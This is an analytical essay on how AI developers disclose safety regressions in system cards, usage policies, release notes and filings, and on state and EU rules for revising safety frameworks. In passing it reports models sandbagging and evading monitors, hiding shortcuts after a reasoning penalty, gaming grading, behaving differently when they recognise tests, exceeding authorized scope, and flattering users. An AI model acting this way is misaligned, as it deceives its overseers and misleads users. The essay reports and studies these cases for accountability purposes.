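Correcting an old system card can make a later increase in risk visible. In the changelog of its card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic corrected the alignment risk from "low" to "very low". It then rated the next models in that line, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, as "low". Without the correction, both cards would have had the same label, and readers would have seen no sign of an increase.

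Some regressions are fixed before a system card is published. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early version of that model rarely refused requests in a benchmark on evading biological screening when OpenAI's separate classifiers were off. Early versions of GPT-6 Astra had refused under similar conditions. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request before releasing the model on November 17. The versions with full production safeguards had refused throughout. Customers never got the weaker version, so this was not a regression between the two products. But it suggests that a protection can be lost between versions without the developer noticing, and that comparing launch results won't show how often this happens.

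### GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor

OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 shows several of these problems and also includes a prominent admission. The table below compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released eight weeks earlier. The three right-hand columns cover, in order, the opening of OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, down to its section on computer use; the system card's seven-point safety summary; and the rest of the system card.

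| Safety measure | Change from GPT-5.6 Sol | Opening of launch post | Summary | Rest of card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exceeding its authorized scope on a hard or impossible task | Improved, from 48% to 0% | Yes | In general terms | Yes |
| Serious misaligned behavior in simulated coding tasks | Improved, about half as many flags | No | Yes | Yes |
| Resistance to jailbreaks | Improved | No | Yes | Yes |
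| Resistance to indirect prompt injection | Improved, from 96.23% to 99.79% | No | Without figures | Yes |
| Protections for users under 18 | Improved in all six categories | No | Yes | Yes |
| Monitorability | Worsened | No | Yes | Yes |
| Safe responses to hateful requests that include images | Worsened, but not significantly | No | No | Yes |
| Two older prompt-injection tests | No comparison, because OpenAI retired them | No | No | Yes |

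The summary included all five improvements and one of the two declines. This is an illustration and can't be used to estimate a rate, because the card has far more than eight results and a different selection would give different proportions.

OpenAI's choices here look mostly reasonable. It put the serious decline in the summary and left the doubtful one in the body, as a good summary should. It also gave the bad news plenty of space, with about 28 pages on monitorability compared with 23 on alignment, where much of the good news is, according to the contents list in OpenAI's PDF of the card.

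OpenAI reports its results on hateful image requests less even-handedly. It says that Astra's results on image inputs "generally improved" and that the regression on hate "is not statistically significant", meaning that chance could easily explain it. This doesn't rule out a real decline, since a small test can miss one. OpenAI also applies the significance check only to the result that got worse. If some of the improvements in the same table were equally small, chance may explain them too.

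Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI writes that Astra at least matched Sol on every safety evaluation. The sentence is in the section on challenging prompts and presumably refers only to those tests. Taken literally, it contradicts both the dip on hateful images and the 28 pages on monitorability, and people tend to quote sentences like this without the context.

The most impressive result in the launch post, a drop from 48% to 0%, also needs careful interpretation. It comes from a test that OpenAI designed after an incident involving Hugging Face, and the 48% is for Sol without its production safeguards. Six days after launch, OpenAI revised the card to clarify how its alignment tests relate to Astra's training and to warn that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. The safety summary inside the card now has a sentence directing readers to these limitations.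 The copy of the summary that OpenAI published as a separate web page says that Astra is better at staying within its authorized scope but doesn't mention the limitations.

In the same revision, OpenAI removed a plot from the section on metagaming, which is when a model reasons about how someone will grade or monitor it. OpenAI said it wanted to reduce confusion, and it also added examples of the model's reasoning. The change log records the removal but doesn't show whether the plot's results were favorable to Astra.

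OpenAI presents Astra's cybersecurity ability as a strength in the launch post and as a risk in the summary. In the post, OpenAI advertises a score of 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. The summary's first point is that Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that meets the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) placed Sol at the lower "High" level. Dangerous capabilities often help sell a model, so companies have little reason to hide them. They may still be reluctant to say that a model has crossed a formal threshold, because that usually brings obligations.

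Gallagher quotes Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky on this reluctance. Karnofsky said the company's earlier policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", although he didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls as a result. Such pressure would be hard to detect from a system card because it affects how a company interprets its results, before anyone decides where to publish them.

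### Claude Fable 5.2 and tests that a model can recognize

Anthropic's November 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 led to an argument about one of these interpretations. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed that the models hadn't reached the next biological threshold and, tentatively, that misalignment risk was still low. But he objected to Anthropic's judgment that they hadn't crossed a threshold related to autonomous AI research. METR had just estimated that AI was making research inside Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast, and possibly as much as 3 times.

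The card came out the day before Anthropic said in its prospectus that it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated research. The two statements may be compatible, because a card assesses particular models, but someone who read only the card would have seen only the more reassuring statement.

Anthropic also reported a worse result for evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested. This result affects how much readers can trust some of the others. In Anthropic's automated audit, a judge model scored each transcript using tools that partly reveal what is going on inside the model being tested. A high score meant the tested model appeared to treat the situation as a test and to let this influence a real choice. Mythos 5.2 scored high on 43% of transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Claude Opus 5.

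In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) credits Anthropic with measuring this awareness and acknowledging that it lowers confidence in the model's safety. But cheema objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behavior, or in which direction.

In a made-up example, a model misbehaves in 10% of the situations it takes to be real, and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test 35% of the time, an audit will find misbehavior in 6.5% of transcripts. If its successor has the same tendencies but suspects a test 43% of the time, the audit will find 5.7%. The company would report an improvement of about an eighth, although the two models behave identically in real use. The effect could also run the other way, if a model misbehaves more when it thinks nothing is at stake. Without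 an estimate of the effect's size, readers know they should adjust Anthropic's alignment results but not by how much.

### When a card conflicts with the company's own framework

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026. It was the first model the company rated "High" for cybersecurity, and Gallagher argues that under OpenAI's framework this rating required safeguards against misalignment. In the introduction to the model's safety report, OpenAI wrote that it was "activating associated safeguards". On page 29, it acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

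In its defense, OpenAI said the framework was ambiguous and that it had meant the misalignment safeguards to apply only to models that can also act autonomously over long periods. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, concluded that the wording wasn't ambiguous.

Even if OpenAI is right about what it meant, the safeguard might never apply under its reading, because it would cover only models capable of long-range autonomy, and the company says it has no robust way to test for that. OpenAI deserves some credit for putting the problem in writing, since it could have just repeated the claim from the introduction. But the introduction gives no reason to expect trouble, and most people who read it won't reach page 29.

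xAI had a plainer conflict in August 2025. Its new framework ruled out deploying a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, the honesty test. One week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a score of 71.9%. xAI's explanation was that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher replies that the danger of losing control is arguably greater for coding models, because they often act as agents with access to real systems. xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49%, just inside the limit.

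xAI's argument has some merit, since a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs in conversation may be weak evidence of how it writes code. But the company had published the rule only a week earlier and could have included the exception then. Now that xAI has dropped the limit, another model with a score of 71.9% would not break any numerical rule. Counts of broken commitments are therefore a poor way to compare companies, because a company can lower its count by making vaguer promises.

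### Bad news that companies volunteered

OpenAI's admission about monitorability is the strongest counterexample to the idea that companies bury their worst results. In tests where OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform on evaluations without detection. It could also sometimes get past OpenAI's internal monitors when asked to carry out sabotage. OpenAI surrounded this with reassurance, stressing that it had mostly told the model to be evasive and that Astra violated fewer restrictions than Sol overall. That context is relevant, and it didn't stop the news from spreading. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) came out the next day under a headline ending "admits it is better at hiding". (It was OpenAI that did the admitting.)

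OpenAI probably had several reasons to disclose the finding. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had also evaluated Astra's monitorability, and the card has a section on that work, so OpenAI wasn't the only organization that knew. OpenAI also used the finding to argue for new auditing methods that don't depend on reading a model's reasoning. And businesses that rely on reading that reasoning needed to know about the finding.

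In October 2026, Google voluntarily disclosed a training mistake in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026). During one training run, it had accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, so the penalty had trained the model not to mention its shortcuts. A report that gave only the first number would have been accurate, but it would have presented a serious regression as an improvement.

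Google described this accident to explain why it doesn't penalize what its models write in their reasoning. The accident supported a policy the company was already defending, which makes it easier to admit. The admission was still useful, because other developers could easily make the same mistake and see only the encouraging number. In the same account, Google said that Gemini 4 Argon had tried to game its grading in rare cases during training.

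Anthropic was open about declines in its September 2026 system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. It reported mixed results on harmlessness and a rise in alignment risk from very low to low in the executive summary, the part of a card that people are most likely to read. Its policy calls for assessments of this kind, so Anthropic had more choice about where to put the rating than about whether to give one. It could also have left out the previous rating, so that readers would have needed the old card to see the change.

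Less flattering details often get a single sentence. In the Astra card's section on internal use, OpenAI says it paused internal workloads that didn't comply with its new safeguards until they did. So some work had been running without the required protections, but OpenAI doesn't say in that passage how much or for how long. In the summary, OpenAI describes the stricter internal controls at some length but leaves out the workloads that fell short of them. The omission is small, but it is a clearer example of a summary favoring good news than anything in the table above, because both facts concern the same safeguards.

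The prominent admissions from OpenAI and Google came with an argument or a research plan. This is roughly what one would expect if companies' willingness to disclose bad news depends on how it makes them look. A developer that reports a problem it has found, explained and begun to study can even seem more careful than its rivals. A handful of examples can't establish this, though, and outsiders can't examine the admissions that companies decided not to make.

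### Two indices of disclosure

Zhu counted unannounced changes to frameworks, but there doesn't seem to be an equivalent count for system cards. Two broader indices track how open companies are over time.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) scored developers out of 100 on how much they disclose about their models, including how they build them and how people use them. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, after rising in the previous edition. Part of the drop may come from changes to the index, which make editions hard to compare, as with system cards. The 2025 edition used new indicators and included Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney tied for last, at 14. But IBM scored 95, so a high score was still possible with the new indicators.

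The five companies in the index that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for leading developers, scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid the embarrassment of a low score but have little to gain from a high one. This fits Chae and colleagues' finding that a more detailed card doesn't increase a model's downloads.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) shows a less dramatic decline. Of the eight companies also graded in winter 2025, four got a lower overall grade in summer 2026, three stayed the same and only Meta improved. Seven experts gave the grades, reviewing evidence up to June 3 and choosing their own weights. They also found that reassuring public statements by the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI didn't match those companies' commercial conduct or their positions on legislation.

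Anthropic received a B+ for information sharing, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a B−, and the other six companies a D+ or lower. The ten indicators behind these grades cover a lot besides candor about bad results, including whether a company publishes its system prompts, has signed voluntary commitments, answered the institute's own survey, and endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence. None of them directly compares how a company reports worse results with how it reports better ones. The panel credited Alibaba Cloud with disclosing its models' tendency towards misalignment more openly than its peers did, but it still got a D for information sharing.

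## What launch posts, usage policies and release notes put first

Most people never open a system card. They see a launch post, a notice about new terms or a headline, so what they learn depends largely on what the company put first. A company can also make a regression less noticeable by announcing it on the same day as something more exciting.

No study seems to have sorted AI companies' announcements into safety improvements and rollbacks and compared how prominently each is reported. Zhu measured whether a company's account identifies a change, so a change in the first sentence counts the same as one in the last. ConductAtlas' *Policy Drift Analysis*, a commercial tracker, rates one of three significant changes to Anthropic's policies since March 2026 as negative for consumers and two as neutral. But these ratings apply to the policies themselves, not to how Anthropic announced them,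 and a change that is bad for consumers can be good for safety. Individual cases can show how a gap in publicity might arise, but not how large it is.

### Anthropic's usage policy of October 2026

On October 8, 2026, Anthropic published a new usage policy, effective November 12. *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026) compares it with the September 2025 version and finds that some rules became narrower and others wider. The table below shows five of the changes and whether Anthropic named them in the introduction to its announcement (the three paragraphs before the first section heading).

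| Change | Effect | Named in the introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on sustained, needless cruelty toward Anthropic's models | Stricter | Yes |
| Controls for when Claude operates physical equipment | Stricter | Yes |
| Action against customers on suspicion of a violation, where Anthropic previously had to learn of one | Stricter | No |
| End of the ban on personalized vote or campaign targeting | Looser | No |
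| Removal of automated news content from the list of high-risk uses | Looser | No |

The equipment rules are probably the most substantial improvement. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* requires that a qualified person be able to watch the equipment and stop it at any time, and that the equipment stop or hold a safe state if it loses its connection to Claude. The equipment, or a controller independent of the model, must enforce any limits on speed, force or temperature, so these limits should hold even when the model makes a mistake.

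One of the rules that Anthropic loosened treated automatically generated content for publication as high-risk, so a person had to review it and readers had to be told that AI was involved. The old policy also barred "personalized vote or campaign targeting based on individual profiles or data", and the title of its elections section included "Targeted Campaign Activities". Anthropic removed both the ban and those words from the title.

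Anthropic disclosed that it had loosened the targeting rule. It published the whole policy five weeks before the policy took effect, and its announcement post, *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), has a separate section on elections. But that section's heading, "Refocusing our elections section", doesn't show whether the rules became stricter or looser, and neither do Microsoft's "adjusting" and Google DeepMind's "sharpened". In the introduction, Anthropic says that most of the updates clarify existing rules. The elections section, which covers a rule that Anthropic dropped, comes second, after a section on deceptive campaigns that is largely about reorganization. Anthropic says that its policy already prohibited the networks of fake accounts and news sites described in that first section, and that it has gathered the scattered rules into one place.

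Dropping the rule may have been a fair correction. Read literally, it prohibited a campaign from using Claude to write one letter for renters and another for homeowners, which campaigns have done by hand for decades. The new policy still bans false claims about candidates, fake endorsements and automated messages that hide from voters that they are automated. But AI makes it easy to write a different message for every voter, and the old rule was the one that covered honest persuasion tailored to individuals.

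The old ban applied until nine days after the November 3 midterm elections, so the timing doesn't suggest that Anthropic wanted to help campaigns in them. However, six days after announcing the new policy, Anthropic published *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), which opens with how the company has "continued to strengthen" its election safeguards. That can be true of its monitoring and testing even though it was about to drop a rule, but someone who read only the opening would think that every change strengthened the safeguards.

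### What the press reported

Early coverage was mostly about Anthropic's ban on cruelty to chatbots. Shanklin (2026), in *Anthropic bans 'sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior'*, reported it the day it was announced. Sood (2026), in *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude*, and Kimmins (2026), in *AI Giant Bans Users Who Bully Its Chatbot*, followed the next day. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic Says You Can't Be Cruel to Claude Anymore* (2026) also mentioned the wider update, which it described as clarifying existing rules and adding safeguards, including some against election interference.

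The line under Shanklin's headline was that Anthropic was "also tightening its election policy ahead of the midterms". Shanklin may have meant other parts of the elections section, but a reader would be unlikely to guess from this line that the company was lifting a ban, or that the new policy would take effect only after the election.

Anthropic gave the cruelty ban little prominence. It mentioned the subject last in the introduction to its post, and the ban is the last of nine items in a policy list that starts with suicide and self-harm. Sood traces the interest in the ban to a screenshot that Jane Manchun Wong posted on X. Journalists picked the strangest item from a long list, as they usually do, and it drew attention away from the rest. A company could exploit this habit by announcing a loosened rule alongside something odd, but there is no evidence that Anthropic did so.

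Rijo reported the change in campaign targeting in the first line under the headline, on the day the policy took effect. Rijo's site, PPC Land, covers online marketing, so its readers had a practical interest in which kinds of targeting were now allowed.

### The hidden limit in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with two kinds of restriction, and publicized one of them from the start. When classifiers detected a question about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation (training one model on another's outputs), a weaker model, Opus 4.8, answered instead, according to *Anthropic's most powerful model comes with a kill switch aimed at you* (Toohey, 2026). Anthropic said this happened in less than 5% of sessions and admitted that the filters would sometimes catch harmless requests.

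The other restriction was for people building advanced AI models. Anthropic said in the system card that it would identify "requests targeting frontier LLM development" and "limit effectiveness" without notifying the user (quoted in Willison, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, 2026). The News International's *Anthropic explains why Claude Fable 5's safety guardrails were invisible* (2026) gives work on training pipelines and chip designs as examples. Toohey's launch-day report doesn't include this restriction.

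Anthropic had disclosed the limit before anyone complained, but few users would see it in the system card, where Willison describes it as "tucked away." Even a user who had read the card couldn't tell when the limit was affecting a particular answer. If Fable 5 gave a researcher poor advice about a training run, the researcher might reasonably have concluded that the problem was too hard for the model, or that the idea was bad. People the rule wasn't aimed at also had reason to worry, because a classifier that makes mistakes could have weakened their answers without their knowledge. Anthropic could have solved this with a notice at the moment of use, but not by adding detail to the system card.

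Critics reacted within hours. The News International reports that SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, and others called the limit "secret sabotage". The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5* quotes Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, calling the covert approach "shockingly hostile".

Anthropic then told Wired that it would make the safeguard visible. "We made the wrong tradeoff and we apologize for not getting the balance right", the company said. Reports differ on the date. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) is datelined June 10, while The News International dates the apology to June 11, the day Anthropic recorded the new safeguard in the system card's changelog.

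Anthropic stopped hiding the restriction but kept it in place. It now openly routes requests to build rival frontier models to an Opus model, much as it did with biology questions at launch. Headlines such as *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* (Dent, 2026) could easily suggest that the company had dropped the restriction altogether. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred that Anthropic drop the restriction.

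It's hard to say whether the original restriction was a safety improvement or a rollback. Someone who thinks faster AI development by others is dangerous would see an added safeguard, while a researcher who relied on Fable 5 would see a less trustworthy product. It is clearer that Anthropic gave two similar restrictions in the same release very different prominence. It may have had a technical reason, because people can evade a filter more easily if they can see when it activates. But the company then had to explain the less prominent one in an apology, under headlines containing the word "sabotaged", when it could have explained it in its own words on launch day.

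Two months later, Anthropic loosened another of Fable 5's safeguards, a change many customers wanted. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company cut blocked biology requests by about 85% to reduce false positives, but continued to bar work in fields such as virology and toxicology that could help people do harm.

A company can advertise this kind of loosening as an improvement, and it may well be one. Suppose a filter blocks 1,000 requests a day, 900 of them harmless, and the company loosens it so that it blocks only 150. The 850 newly allowed requests could all be harmless, or as many as 100 could be dangerous. Blocked requests fall by 85% in both cases. To judge the effect on safety, readers also need to know what share of dangerous requests the filter catches before and after the change, but customers are much less likely to ask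 for that number.

### OpenAI's over-agreeable update

In its release notes of April 25, 2025, OpenAI announced an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The company listed better timing in saving memories and stronger problem-solving in science and mathematics. It also said that subtle changes to how the model responded made it more proactive and better at steering conversations toward productive outcomes.

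Users noticed that the model had become sycophantic, meaning it flattered people and agreed with them whether or not they were right. They posted screenshots of it praising deliberately terrible business ideas and, more worryingly, supporting a person who said they had stopped taking their medication. On April 27, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that recent updates had made the model too sycophantic. The company began restoring the previous version the next day and published an explanation on April 29.

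That first explanation was fairly general. OpenAI said it had put too much weight on short-term user feedback. In a longer account on May 2, it said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy. The new version had done well in the company's standard tests and in a trial with a small group of users, but some expert testers had said before the release that the model's behavior felt slightly off. None of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy, so it had to weigh the testers' impressions against good scores. It decided to release the model, which it now called the wrong decision.

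OpenAI also admitted that it had communicated the update poorly. It hadn't actively announced the update because it expected the changes to be subtle, and the release notes hadn't contained enough information. It promised to announce future updates to ChatGPT's models whether or not they seemed subtle, and to explain known limitations alongside the improvements.

This admission was prominent and unusually detailed, but it doesn't show that OpenAI readily publicizes regressions. A huge number of people had already seen this one, so staying silent would have gained the company almost nothing. OpenAI could also announce the fix together with the problem, which is much easier than announcing a problem it can't yet solve. Its admission about GPT-6 Astra's monitorability is better evidence of candor, since ordinary users would never have noticed that decline.

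OpenAI had never run the relevant test, so it probably had no bad result to leave out of the release notes. It had only a few people's doubts, and release notes have no natural place for those. Release notes describe what a team set out to improve, so if nobody checks for side effects, they will contain only good news even when the people writing them are entirely honest. OpenAI's promise to list known limitations would help, but only with limitations the company has looked for.

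### Edits to web pages and filings

Companies make some changes without announcing them. In early March 2025, the Midas Project noticed that Anthropic had removed a set of voluntary commitments from its transparency hub. Anthropic and other leading developers had made these commitments with the Biden administration in 2023. They included sharing information about AI risks with other companies and governments, and researching bias and discrimination. A separate commitment about AI-generated sexual abuse images stayed on the site.

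TechCrunch reported the removal on March 5. Donald Trump had revoked Biden's executive order on AI that January, which made the removal look like a political concession. Anthropic said it remained committed to the 2023 pledges and that its transparency pages still showed its progress on them. It said it would add a section stating where its work matched the pledges, to prevent further confusion.

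If that was accurate, Anthropic had weakened its public record but not its commitments, which makes the edit hard to classify in a count of safety regressions. The company could have avoided the story by disclosing the edit in one sentence, and it wrote more than that once a reporter asked. Its failure to do so at the time suggests carelessness at least as much as concealment, since an outside group was known to be monitoring the site.

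OpenAI dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement in the annual filing that it must make to the US tax authority as a nonprofit. In the filing for 2023, the mission was to build AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In the filing for 2024, it was to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Alnoor Ebrahim, who studies nonprofit accountability at Tufts University, pointed out the change in an article for The Conversation in February 2026, and the missing word soon made headlines.

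The deletion of "safely" is less damning than those headlines suggest. The new wording closely follows the mission sentence in OpenAI's 2018 charter, which never included the word, though the charter discusses safety at length elsewhere. OpenAI could therefore say it was bringing an obscure form into line with its best-known public statement. The other deletion, about financial return, is arguably more revealing, because OpenAI was restructuring to make it easier to raise money from investors.

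Neither edit shows that the companies changed how they test or protect their models, but both show the limits of relying on announcements. A tax form has no changelog and becomes public long after the year it describes, and few people would think to check one for a change in how a company describes its purpose.

### How to measure the publicity gap

A study of prominence would have to start from the changes and not from the announcements, because a sample of announcements leaves out whatever the companies didn't announce. For each change, coders would see only the old and new text, or the old and new test results, with the company's name removed. They would record whether the change was an improvement or a regression, and how important it was. Other coders would then look for it in what the company published and score how easy it was to find:

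- 4 if it has its own post, or is in the headline of one
- 3 if an introduction or summary identifies it
- 2 if it appears only in the body of a post or in a changelog
- 1 if it appears only deep in a long document, such as a system card or a tax filing
- 0 if it appears nowhere

On this scale, the fall in GPT-6 Astra's monitorability scores 3 and Fable 5's hidden limit scores 1. The publicity gap would be the share of improvements that score 3 or more, minus the share of regressions that do. Among the five changes in the usage policy table, Anthropic named two of the three stricter rules in its introduction and neither of the looser ones, for a gap of 67 percentage points. That number means very little, because adding half a sentence about campaign targeting to the introduction would have reduced the gap to 17 points.

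Matching changes by importance is the hardest part. Without it, a gap could mean that the improvements were bigger than the regressions, which is also a problem with Zhu's counts. Coders should record the wording separately, because "refocusing" in a headline is less informative than a plain statement in the fourth paragraph. They could measure timing by counting the days between the announcement and the change taking effect. Anthropic gave 35 days' notice of its usage policy, whereas OpenAI acknowledged the problem with GPT-4o about two days after releasing the update. They could measure bundling by counting the other changes the company announced at the same time and noting whether it launched a product that day.

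Studies need to score press coverage separately from what companies publish. In October 2026, Anthropic put cruelty to chatbots last, but a study that measured the company's emphasis by headlines would conclude that it had led with the topic.

If 60% of improvements and 40% of regressions scored 3 or more, such a study would need about 97 of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, assuming that the changes were independent. An easy first step would be to add a column for prominence to Zhu's published data, which contain 187 weakenings and 205 strengthenings and additions. But those changes come from only eight announcements, so they are far from independent. Release notes and usage policies would be a better source of cases, because companies publish far more of them than safety frameworks.

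## What the law requires companies to say about changes

Companies decided for themselves how to report most of the changes described so far. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have now adopted rules on revising safety frameworks. All four require a company to explain why it changed its framework, but none clearly requires it to list every commitment that changed.

### California, the European Union, New York and Illinois

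The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. Its main duties apply to "large frontier developers", which are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The law does not cover models trained with less computation, however capable they are. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update these definitions.

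The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a large developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and review it at least once a year. If the developer makes "a material modification", it must "clearly and conspicuously" publish the modified framework and a justification within 30 days. A company can therefore work under weaker rules for up to 30 days before outsiders see them.

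A large developer must also publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. It can do this in a system card. SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, how a developer manages that risk, and whether a large developer is following its own framework. The ban doesn't cover reasonable statements made in good faith.

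Only the state's Attorney General can sue, for up to $1 million per violation. A company violates the law if it fails to publish a required document or to follow its own framework. Gallagher doubts that such penalties deter anyone, and notes that Anthropic's revenue was reportedly approaching $20 billion a year in early 2026. At that rate, the company would take in $1 million in less than half an hour. California's legislature had earlier passed a much tougher bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, SB 1047 would have required annual outside audits and allowed penalties of up to 10% of the cost of a model's computing for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones.

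The European Union's rules on revisions are in its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that developers can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to Zhu's summary, a signatory must assess its framework at least every twelve months and attach a changelog to each update, stating how and why the framework changed. It must give the update to the EU's AI Office within five business days. Explaining how and why goes further than the justification California requires, but a company could arguably comply by writing one line saying that it made its safeguards less prescriptive. The Act itself allows fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

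New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Its sentence on revisions, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), is almost the same as the one in California's law. The final version cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. But New York gave a new state office the power to write further rules and consider additional "reporting or publication requirements". The office could perhaps require a full list of changes without a new statute.

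Illinois adopted the same 30-day duty in its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). Large developers don't need a framework under this law until January 1, 2028, so the duty will have little effect before then. The biggest addition is an annual independent audit of whether the developer has complied (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Developers must also publish their risk assessment summaries in a machine-readable format. The penalties in the table below come from the engrossed bill, an earlier text of the act.

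| Rules | Who must comply | What they must provide after a revision | Deadline | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, from January 2026 | Developers above 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | New framework and a justification, in public | 30 days | $1 million per violation |
| EU code | Developers that sign | New framework and a changelog, to the AI Office | Five business days | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, under the AI Act |
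| New York, from January 2027 | Same thresholds as California | Same as California | 30 days | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois, from January 2028 | Same thresholds as California | Same as California | 30 days | $1 million, then $3 million |

Congress could override all three state laws. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress preempt state AI laws, and Gallagher notes that the recommendations included no federal requirement for safety frameworks. New York's governor still signed the RAISE amendment a week later, and Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in July. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws "a de facto national compliance standard", because developers of advanced models will operate in those states as well as nationwide. California's law was still in force in September, when Zhu's study came out. If Congress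 overrode the state laws without replacing them, American developers would have to explain revisions only if they had signed the EU code.

### What a company can still leave out

SB 53 doesn't define "material modification". The law refers to a modification of the framework as a whole, whereas Zhu's test for a material change applies to one commitment at a time. A company could therefore reasonably conclude that changing one commitment in a 40-page document isn't material under the law. Anthropic, for example, described its updates in version 3.1 of the Responsible Scaling Policy as minor, while Zhu counted five material changes. If a company decided that a change to the framework required by law wasn't material, it would still have to publish the current text, but it wouldn't have to give a reason for the change.

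xAI's revision of June 30, 2026 shows why the definition matters. Zhu found 44 material changes in it and no published account of any of them. If SB 53 covers xAI, and if the changes amounted to a material modification, the company had until July 30 to publish a justification. It may have decided that the revision wasn't material, or published a justification that Zhu didn't find, or missed the deadline. Outsiders can't tell which, because a company that considers a revision immaterial doesn't have to say so.

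A company can give a reason for a change without making clear what it changed. Microsoft's changelog says it is "adjusting" its update cadence "to align with regulatory obligations", which might well pass as a justification even though it doesn't say whether updates will become more or less frequent. Zhu found no drop in the silent revision rate after SB 53 took effect, which is unsurprising if companies can comply with sentences like Microsoft's.

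The ban on misleading statements fills only part of the gap. Google DeepMind announced in 2025, before the ban took effect, that it had "sharpened" its threshold definitions. If it published the same sentence today, the Attorney General could argue that "sharpened" was misleading because one threshold had lost its only number. The company could reply that it had sharpened other definitions and written the sentence in good faith. Omissions are even harder to challenge, because a changelog can leave out a weakening without containing a false sentence, unless the company claims that the changelog is complete.

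Some of the most useful information goes only to officials. A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, as are reports of critical safety incidents. If a company's internal models became harder to control, the state might learn of it within months, while the public might hear nothing until the company released one of them. The legislature had a fair reason for this secrecy, since publishing such reports could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. But it could have let the public know whether a change increased or reduced risk without revealing the details.

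The EU code similarly gives the AI Office the framework itself, while the public may get only a summary. Zhu points out that the office already has what it needs to calculate a silent revision rate for every signatory. It could publish those rates without revealing anything confidential.

The state laws are weakest on regressions between models. A developer must summarize the results for its new model but doesn't have to compare them with the previous model's. The summaries also cover only catastrophic risk, which SB 53 limits to certain kinds of incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. That definition almost certainly excludes OpenAI's over-agreeable update to GPT-4o and most of the ordinary safety tests in a system card, such as tests of how often a model mishandles hateful requests.

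A company can also loosen its rules between releases. SB 53 requires a developer to list the general restrictions on a model's use when it releases the model, but not to announce when it later drops one, as Anthropic did with its ban on personalized campaign targeting. The developer also describes in its own framework how it decides that a model has changed enough to need a new report, so the dispute over Google's Deep Think update would depend heavily on criteria that Google wrote.

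New York will require large developers to report changes in their business details more exactly than a weakening of their safety thresholds. A large developer must file a statement of its business names, office addresses, main owners and contacts, and renew it whenever any of these changes materially. The state can charge $1,000 for each day that the developer fails to correct false information.

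### Anthropic's two frameworks

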